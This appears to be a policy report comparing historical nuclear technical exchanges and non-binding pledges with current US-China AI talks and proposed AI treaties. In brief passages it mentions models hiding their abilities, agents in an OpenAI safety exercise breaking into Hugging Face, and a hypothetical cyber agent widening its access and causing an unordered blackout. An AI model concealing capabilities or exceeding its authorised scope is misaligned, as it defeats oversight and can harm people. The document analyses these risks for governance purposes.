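The agreement on underground tests did not last long. The experts had relied on data from Rainier, an American underground explosion of 1957, and the United States set off several more in October 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists, explaining that the new data were considerably more reliable. They indicated that the proposed network would have more trouble telling small explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators, who regarded the report as settled, at first refused to reopen it.

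Scientists still agreed quickly on less contentious questions. In 1959 they took less than three weeks to decide how to detect tests far out in space, though *Time* pointed out that governments might never carry out the recommendations. Underground tests remained the obstacle. In March 1962 American officials still thought these tests needed international monitoring, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev would allow no more than three.

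John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev got around the problem of monitoring underground tests by leaving them out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own equipment. Negotiators finished it in less than two weeks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next 30 years.

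The Geneva experts' report led to formal negotiations, since Eisenhower based his offer to negotiate on it. It contributed less to the treaty, which leaders reached by setting aside the experts' hardest problem, monitoring underground tests. Science was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, but governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996.

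### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By 1986 the US Senate had still not approved it, partly because the Reagan administration doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground, which also depends on the rock. A bomb at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, produced stronger distant signals than an equally powerful one in Nevada. Americans who applied a formula based on Nevada tests would therefore overestimate the size of Soviet explosions and suspect cheating.

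In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project's main purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The scientists also wanted data to improve estimates of each test's size. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes Cochran's part in negotiating the agreement. His Soviet partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

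The Americans had instruments running near Semipalatinsk that summer, during a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording once tests resumed. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviets might not want Americans to measure their explosions precisely. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near the site, partly to study how seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

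The governments took over with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at the other's test site. Teams used seismometers and also lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. In 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that drew on these methods. The Senate then approved the treaty, which took effect that December.

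The official experiment clearly contributed to ratification, because the two sides rehearsed methods that they then wrote into the protocol. The private project's contribution is harder to judge. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a reason for mutual distrust and "a pretext for delay" in negotiations. Better monitoring can remove a real reason for distrust, but a government that wants to delay negotiations can find another pretext.

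By 1986 Gorbachev wanted to end nuclear testing, and he could order his military to let Americans in. Doing so was fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union was complying with the existing limit, since a government that was cheating would have had more to lose from American instruments near its test site. The exchange helped the two governments finish a treaty they had already written, but it did not persuade them to accept a new limit. The environmental group had wanted a complete ban, but the United States kept testing until 1992.

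### The US-China laboratory exchange

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of contacts between the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and proposed the exchange himself, so he is hardly neutral about its value.

An exchange between American and Chinese nuclear scientists grew out of a friendship between Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist, and Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos. They had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in the 1960s. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and later arranged for the laboratory's former director to visit China's nuclear test site. American visitors learned enough about the site's geology and tunnels to help the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely,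 according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the American Foreign Service Association.

The official account in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) begins with a State Department request in July 1994. But Hecker says the request followed more than a decade of contact and a proposal from his own laboratory. If he is right, personal ties came before official approval.

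In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of China's weapons research. Their hosts wanted to work together on lasers, accelerators and shock waves as well as on keeping nuclear material secure. Washington approved work only on nonproliferation and safeguards, the procedures for making sure nobody diverts nuclear material, and assigned officials from six agencies to oversee it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material.

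The espionage affair had begun three years earlier, when a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that Beijing had detailed information about the W88, a modern American warhead. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. Newspapers reported on a suspected spy at Los Alamos, and the government held Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The Chinese government broke off all contact with the American laboratories for several years.

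The official exchange was probably not the source of the leak, since the informant came forward two years before the joint projects started, but earlier visits are harder to rule out. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought Chinese scientists were more likely to have used it to inform their own designs than to copy American ones. The official exchange still ended, even though the panel also noted that contacts between laboratories could improve nuclear safety, and *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchange, maintains that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start.

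In 2004 Hecker began trying to revive the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing China's nuclear weapons, wanted a letter from the US government saying that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because officials still believed the Cox Report. Qian would not give way, partly because the report had damaged him personally by suggesting that Chinese weapons scientists owed their success to theft. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) still described resuming the exchanges as a sensitive subject.

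Scientists from China's civilian nuclear institutes kept working with the Americans. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities, and China later opened a nuclear security training centre with American help. Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites benefited indirectly, but the Americans had lost the contacts who could have confirmed this.

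#### Whether it influenced the 1996 test ban

China did sign one important treaty during these years, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. When negotiations began in 1994, the American and Chinese positions looked irreconcilable on several points, including verification (Medeiros 2001). Both countries signed the treaty in September 1996, before the laboratories had begun any joint projects.

A senior official in China's weapons programme told Hecker as early as 1994 that China would sign after a few more tests, which is what happened. So the exchange probably didn't cause the decision, though it gave the Americans an accurate forecast. Earlier contact may have had some effect, since the same official had attended Pugwash meetings, where scientists from rival countries discuss arms control. There is too little evidence to say how much.

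The Americans understood less about the tests. Their hosts said that China needed the tests to make its weapons safer. During the week Hecker's team was in Mianyang, China tested a device without telling them. According to a later history that Hecker cites, this test was mainly for developing more advanced warheads, though a 1996 test did include a safety improvement.

China also built its export control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help, to keep its companies from spreading weapons technology. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that Beijing now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths. An exchange can strengthen another government's institutions without giving the country that helped any control over how they are later used.

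### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

Some exchanges aimed to make weapons more secure rather than to limit them. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, and in December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer described the locks in a public speech. In the 1980s China asked for help with the locks through the former Los Alamos director who had visited its test site. US officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Hecker's team thought China might have got help from Russia instead.

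In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions on sharing safety technology. He argues that the best way to share it depends on how complex it is. Officials can pass on the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech. A complex system requires scientists to work together for a long time, because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down.

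After the Soviet collapse, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for two decades to protect Russian nuclear material from theft. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes this work and the more limited US cooperation with China as successful, but attributes the improvement in security to what the countries did independently as well as together.

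These efforts had little to do with treaties. In their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union did promise to maintain their safeguards against unauthorised use, but they didn't require any particular device. The main benefit of these efforts was safer weapons, which both countries could have had without signing anything.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the coded locks as a precedent for making Chinese AI safer. It also warns that technical help could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that subjects such as risk management and incident reporting may be safer. But if Ding is right, the safest subjects may also be the least useful for complex problems. A Chinese engineer would learn little from a risk management protocol about how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities. An American who taught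 the engineer to do this would have to reveal a good deal about how advanced models work.

From his experience, Hecker thinks Chinese visitors to American laboratories cared less about particular weapons secrets than about how Americans organised research, trained scientists and checked computer models against experiments. This would be a further difficulty, because such knowledge stays useful longer than a single design, and rules about classified documents won't keep visitors from learning it.

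### Whether experts change what governments want

So far the exchanges have looked most useful to governments that already knew what they wanted. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives experts a larger role. He argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect and about what counts as evidence, largely created the idea of nuclear arms control, and that the idea later spread to the Soviet Union.

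His argument starts from the fact that no leader had ever experienced a war between two nuclear powers. Leaders' expectations of such a war therefore depended on theories and models, which specialists supplied. Politicians adopted some of the specialists' ideas and ignored others. The ideas that American officials adopted then spread to their Soviet counterparts, and the two governments put them into practice in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

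The treaty is a good test because its central idea is not obvious. A rival may fear that a missile defence, though it looks harmless, will stop it from retaliating, and may build more missiles to get through. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone would object to defence. Five years later his government signed the treaty. If Soviet leaders had come to accept the American theory, experts had changed what those leaders thought was in their interest. In the game described in the previous section, the experts would have changed the payoffs as well as each side's estimate of the other.

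There are other explanations for the 1972 agreements. Moscow had reason to fear falling behind American missile defences, and it could limit them by treaty whatever it thought of the theory. American motives were mixed too. The historian James Cameron notes that the agreements fitted the arms control theorist Thomas Schelling's ideas. But in *The Double Game* (2018) he argues that presidents from Kennedy to Richard Nixon used strategic language to hide their real beliefs while dealing with pressure from Congress and the public. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping Nixon's missile defence system.

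Experts may still have mattered, because scientists who opposed the system gave senators arguments against it. Adler also accepts that politicians choose which ideas succeed, and he describes the American community as several factions with some common ground. The most defensible version of his claim is that experts widened the range of agreements that leaders could imagine and defend, which is weaker than saying they persuaded reluctant leaders to sign.

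### Leaders' wishes and famous successes

Exchanges may work only when leaders already want an agreement. This is hard to test if the only evidence of what leaders wanted is the agreement they signed, but there is earlier evidence in all three cases involving nuclear tests. The Soviet Union announced a halt to testing before the 1958 conference, Gorbachev began a moratorium before American seismometers arrived, and before the laboratories started joint work, the Chinese official told Hecker that China would sign.

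The sceptic is probably right that experts seldom create the will to sign a treaty, but that will is not always enough to bring one into force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect sixteen years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, partly for lack of better measurement. A technical exchange can make a real difference at that stage, even if it would have achieved nothing with hostile leaders.

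The choice of cases is also a problem, because historians write more about exchanges that came before famous treaties than about those that led to nothing. Months after the 1958 experts agreed on their network, another group met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. Western delegates wanted to study inspection techniques, while Soviet delegates wanted to discuss political measures such as troop cuts. The meeting ended in December without an agreement. The US-China talks of May 2024 had a similar mismatch in what the two sides wanted to discuss.

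Even a successful technical exchange may lead to little. In 1989 Cochran and Velikhov organised another experiment, in which American scientists used a radiation detector to find a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The two governments later announced limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but they left those limits out of the binding treaty and provided for no inspections.

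Four well-known cases are too few to estimate how much technical exchanges between rivals contributed to treaties. That would require knowing how often leaders who want an agreement reach one without such exchanges. Suppose treaties followed in 10 of 20 periods when willing leaders let their experts meet. The meetings made no difference if willing leaders also succeed half the time without them, but they may have mattered a great deal if such leaders succeed only a fifth of the time. Nobody has a good count of the periods with meetings or of those without. Exchange is clearly not always necessary, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without years of prior technical contact.

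### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Three factors help explain why the exchanges turned out so differently: whether both sides could measure the activity, who owned the technology, and whether powerful people at home protected the exchange.

| Exchange | Could both sides measure the activity? | Who owned the technology? | Political cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Well above ground, poorly below it | States | Both leaders |
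| Seismic monitoring, 1986–1990 | Yes, with known margins of error | States, though private Americans ran the first stations | Gorbachev, and later both governments |
| US-China laboratories, 1990s | Amounts of nuclear material, but not warhead design | States | A few American officials, with strong opponents in Congress |
| US-Russia nuclear security, from 1992 | Amounts of nuclear material | States | Strong support from senators of both parties |

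Hecker helped to start laboratory cooperation with both Russia and China on much the same problem. The Russian programme lasted about twenty years and the Chinese one about five. The Russian programme lasted longer in large part because it had political cover from Congress, which had created and paid for the wider programme of help to Russia. It also mattered that Russian scientists were their American colleagues' equals, whereas China had more to learn, and that Washington worried about Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

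#### Measurement

AI meets this condition only in part. Governments can count chips and estimate the compute behind a training run, but they can't tell from either how dangerous the resulting model is. In 1988 scientists could check one way of measuring an explosion's size in kilotons against another, but AI testers have no comparable unit for how likely a model is to escape its operators' control.

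The Geneva experts relied too heavily on one explosion, and when better data arrived, it looked to the other side like a change of terms. American and Chinese testers could face a similar problem, because any danger threshold they agree on for this year's models will almost certainly have to change for next year's. They should agree in advance on how either side can introduce new evidence and how often they will review the threshold.

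#### Ownership

The US and Soviet governments owned the nuclear test sites they opened to each other in 1988. Private companies own the leading American AI models, and even government testers at CAISI need the companies' agreement to test them. The US government therefore can't offer China access to a leading model as easily as it offered the Soviet Union access to the Nevada test site.

The seismic project suggests a partial solution. Private American scientists arranged the first stations before their government was ready to take part, and AI researchers could do something similar with open-weight models. They would still need Beijing's approval, as Cochran needed Gorbachev's.

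#### Political cover

Trump personally directed Bessent to set up the AI dialogue, so it has better protection at the top of government than the laboratory exchange ever had, but that may not protect it from Congress. Hecker says that a recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, which accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, "sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report". Official cooperation on nuclear security has already collapsed. In July 2026, NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, was still trying to keep experts talking at the training centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

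An espionage case at an American AI company could end the new dialogue even if it had nothing to do with the talks. No rules can fully prevent that, but Qian's unsuccessful request suggests a precaution. The two governments could state in writing at the start that the exchange is legal and useful to both, and keep an agreed record of what each side discloses. Agreeing on that statement would be much easier now than after a scandal.

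## Promises without treaty force

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have so far promised each other about AI is a treaty, and a written statement that an exchange is legal and useful would not be one either. They have made non-binding promises before, and one of those promises seems to have changed behaviour for a while.

### What makes an agreement binding

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another.

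The 1963 test ban is legally binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to a third party. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but consists mostly of general language. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet bloc and the West set out fairly precise principles on borders and human rights, but made clear that the text was not legally binding. The European Community's early competition rules were vague, but its members let a court interpret them, and its rulings gradually filled in the detail. Without such a court, each government interprets a vague rule for itself, so precision matters more.

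Whether a promise between states is legally binding depends mainly on whether they meant it to be. The promise doesn't always have to be in a signed document. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation.

An agreement can also be binding without anyone enforcing it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. A state harmed by a breach can demand reparation or retaliate in proportion, but usually has to do so itself. Still, a government that breaks a treaty is expected to defend itself by citing the text and its exceptions, not just its interests. Abbott and colleagues leave open how much difference this makes in practice when there is no strong third party.

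The table compares three US-China promises with three of these older agreements. The ratings of the older ones follow Abbott and colleagues.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Legally binding | High | Almost none |
| Vienna Ozone Convention, 1985 | Legally binding | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Explicitly not binding in law | Moderate | Little |
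| US-China cyber pledge, 2015 | Political | Moderate, but depends on intent | None |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Political | Narrow subject, but "control" is undefined | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Political at most | Low | None |

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

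Whether the pledge applies therefore depends largely on why a government stole something. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of an American jet engine. The pledge covers the theft if they want the design for a state-owned company's airliner, but not if they want it for a fighter. The same company might make both, and the best evidence of the hackers' purpose would be orders that only Beijing can see. Kimmel points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The two governments set up regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime, but no independent body to settle disputes.

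There is some evidence that Chinese hacking fell. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began in 2014, before the pledge. In May of that year, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and in the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

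The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was by then well outside the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing companies' secrets in association with China's intelligence service. Beijing denied the accusations.

The pledge probably helped for a year or two, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the threatened sanctions. If the threat was mostly responsible, the case shows that a government can pressure another to keep a promise that isn't legally binding. It would then be a poor guide to promises that carry no penalty, such as those made at Lima and Shenzhen.

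### Human control over nuclear weapons

Both governments' published accounts of their November 2024 meeting in Lima include the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle is clearer than a promise about military decisions in general, because launching a nuclear weapon is a distinct act that very few people can order.

The promise still leaves "control" undefined. If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, the president would make the final decision, but everything he knew about the attack might come from that system. The promise was also easy to make, since there is little sign that either government wanted to let a machine order a launch, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on something they do want.

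Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help American forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles, according to Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report. Some researchers also think AI could speed up American nuclear decisions in a crisis and leave rivals less time to react. The United States could do all of this and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a human ordered any launch.

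According to the same summary, no official talks on the subject followed the statement, and Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin talked in Shenzhen about reducing nuclear risks without mentioning AI's role in nuclear weapons.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

The understanding on military AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes in full:

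- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first covers every military decision AI makes, however small. The second covers only major actions, though it might require human involvement throughout. The third requires a human only at the launch of a major operation, so it could allow AI to run the rest. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have meant to draw these distinctions, but an official trying to follow the understanding would have to choose one of the three.

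The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the call to keep AI under human control to Xi alone, but reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi's phrase could also mean something different in Beijing. Kimmel warns that when Chinese officials call for AI to be "controllable", they may be thinking of protecting national security and domestic technology from foreign threats.

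VOA reported in late November that no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding. Udinmwen adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

Bessent may well be right that Xi agreed in the meeting, since the principle is close to what Xi said in public. But Beijing could later deny promising anything about military decisions without contradicting its published account.

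### The Shenzhen wording on three cases

The hardest terms to apply are "involved" and "major".

Suppose a targeting system proposes 300 strikes during a ten-hour shift, and one officer has to approve each. The officer has an average of two minutes per strike, and only seconds when many proposals arrive together. This practice fits all three of Bessent's descriptions because a human is involved every time. But Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* points out that approval can become a formality if the officer has neither the time nor the independent information to check the machine. People also tend to trust automated advice even when it is wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

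It is just as unclear whether the strikes are major. Destroying one truck is not a major operation, but 300 strikes in a day add up to a large one, and Bessent's wording leaves open whether to judge each strike separately or all of them together. Both militaries have reasons to keep decisions fast. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their opponents. He thinks that unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans, commanders may come to rely on machines under wartime pressure.

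A ship's crew can switch on a missile-defence gun that then finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying just above the sea may come into view only 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it would arrive in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. Neither navy is likely to accept a reading that requires a human to approve every shot, because the ship might sink while waiting for approval.

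The alternative is to count the person who switched the gun on as involved. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons in general as selecting and attacking targets without further approval once a human activates them. The same reading would allow a commander to release attack drones over a city and let them select whom to kill. Shooting down a missile is probably not a major action, so Bessent's two narrower descriptions would allow it anyway. But if the gun misidentified an airliner as a missile, a routine defensive shot could kill hundreds of people.

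The third case is a cyber operation. An officer tells an AI agent to map the computers that run a rival's power grid. The agent gets in, tries to widen its access and shuts down electricity to an air defence base. A human started the operation, but nobody chose the blackout. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in July, when agents in a safety exercise broke into Hugging Face. The operation was only reconnaissance when the officer ordered it, and it became major because of what the agent did. If an intelligence agency ran it, the government could also say it was not a military operation.

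The Shenzhen wording handles this case worst, and the case may also be the most dangerous. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation, either capital could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

A better rule would specify what the human has to decide. It could require a commander to approve both the target and the intended effect of any AI-directed strike or cyber operation against the other side, except when defending against missiles already in flight. That would rule out the drones over the city, and the blackout would be a violation because no commander had approved it. The rule would do little about the hurried officer, since outsiders can't see how carefully someone reads a screen.

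### Why governments make such promises

The main attraction of non-binding promises is speed. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi reached their understanding at a single meeting in Shenzhen. In Geneva that same week, countries were still arguing about autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, its 128 members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules, Anews reports, so part of the dispute was about whether to make them law.

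The American position in Geneva is compatible with what Bessent described. A government can accept that humans should be involved in military decisions and still refuse a legal duty that would restrict its weapons. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) observes that states often prefer softer arrangements. A US president can make a political promise without asking the Senate to approve a treaty, and can revise it as the technology changes. Washington's opposition to binding commitments in Geneva suggests that it does not currently see its understanding with China as a step towards binding rules.

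A quick promise can have large effects. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or verification. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises.

A promise also gives other people a standard to cite. Soviet newspapers printed the Helsinki Final Act, and in 1976 dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report their government's violations of it. The 2015 cyber pledge also had a wider influence, since G20 leaders endorsed a similar rule two months later. The Shenzhen understanding is hard to cite because it has no agreed text.

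### Why they may not last

A vague promise can be worse than none if it replaces more serious work. Kimmel suggests that both governments may want an announcement to improve a difficult summit, look responsible, or delay binding rules. A government might point to Shenzhen as proof that it has dealt with military AI without changing any of its procedures.

A promise between two leaders may also lapse when either leaves office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office. Biden had about two months left when he and Xi made the Lima statement, which may help explain why no talks followed.

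The cyber pledge is a partial counterexample. It survived a change of president on paper, since the first Trump administration and the Chinese government reaffirmed it in October 2017, but it did not stop the hacking that American officials complained about a year later. Treaties are not permanent either. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

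Some weaknesses of the Shenzhen understanding would be easy to fix. At the G20 summit in Miami in December, Trump and Xi could publish the same sentence in English and Chinese, with a short list of the decisions it covers. If they could not agree even on that, it would suggest they had understood different things in Shenzhen.

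## The case for and against a binding treaty

Even if Trump and Xi published a joint sentence in Miami on military AI, either could drop it without breaking international law. A binding treaty would remove that freedom, at least on paper. Researchers have proposed several AI treaties, which differ greatly in how much they would prohibit.

### Three kinds of treaty

The narrowest treaty would ban particular uses of AI. The two countries could make the Lima statement on nuclear weapons binding, or promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests the promise on cyberattacks as an early joint declaration, but governments could also put it in a treaty. A ban on uses would do little to reduce the risk of losing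 control of AI, because companies could still train any model they liked.

A conditional treaty would restrict a model only once it crossed a risk threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a version in which developers who use more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo audits. A network of government safety institutes could then order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Earlier proposals set the compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training), a 10,000-fold range.

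A conditional treaty would have to define unacceptable risk, which is difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has said that such tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. A treaty that required regulators to prove a model dangerous could be very weak, because they would seldom be able to stop one. Requiring developers to prove safety instead could make the treaty so strict that they might never be able to release a model.

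The broadest proposals would halt all training above a fixed level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines ways to do this through chip supply, licences and controls on the hardware itself. Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft in November 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

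| Subject | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring required above 10²² |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| Declarations | Within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
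| Inspections of suspicious sites | Up to 20 a year in each country |
| Disputes | The accused country acknowledges a concern within 36 hours and explains itself within five days |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

The limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training a forbidden model in a month would take nearly 400 H100s, far more than the treaty would let anyone keep undeclared.

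These limits would stop frontier training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the permitted amount of computing power to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations, including runs in other member countries. The council would also approve inspections of suspicious sites, so a final text would have to prevent either country from vetoing an inspection of itself.

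Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a compute limit would fail without this ban. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 100 times as much compute.

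They also accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. But they argue that racing is more dangerous, and that a few people who controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. They concede that no government is yet willing to sign such an agreement.

### Preparing for limits without agreeing to them yet

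In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or mention a treaty. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

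As Fortune (2026) observed, the letter's wording is careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive signed. By one rough count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understates the danger. The signatories left open what limits the tools should eventually enforce, so someone could support the letter and still oppose every treaty described above.

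Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants limits eventually but thinks they are impossible now. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing would resist any serious limit, and probably break any it accepted, because it believes it can catch up with the United States, which is about eight months ahead. He also argues that Washington could not verify compliance. He would tighten export controls until the American lead reached 18 or 24 months. China might then fear American models enough to want talks that put "even modest constraints" on them. He thinks China would also comply with a deal, because the United States could use its better AI to catch violations.

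MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for making mutual constraints a goal of the dialogue. But McGuire says Trump should not seek a safety agreement yet, so the three disagree less about the present talks than the criticism suggests.

Under his plan, the United States would have less reason to accept limits once it was two years ahead, and Beijing would know it. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the American lead would take ten months to grow from eight months to 18. McGuire says AI capability is doubling every four months, so by then American models would be more than five times as capable as they are now.

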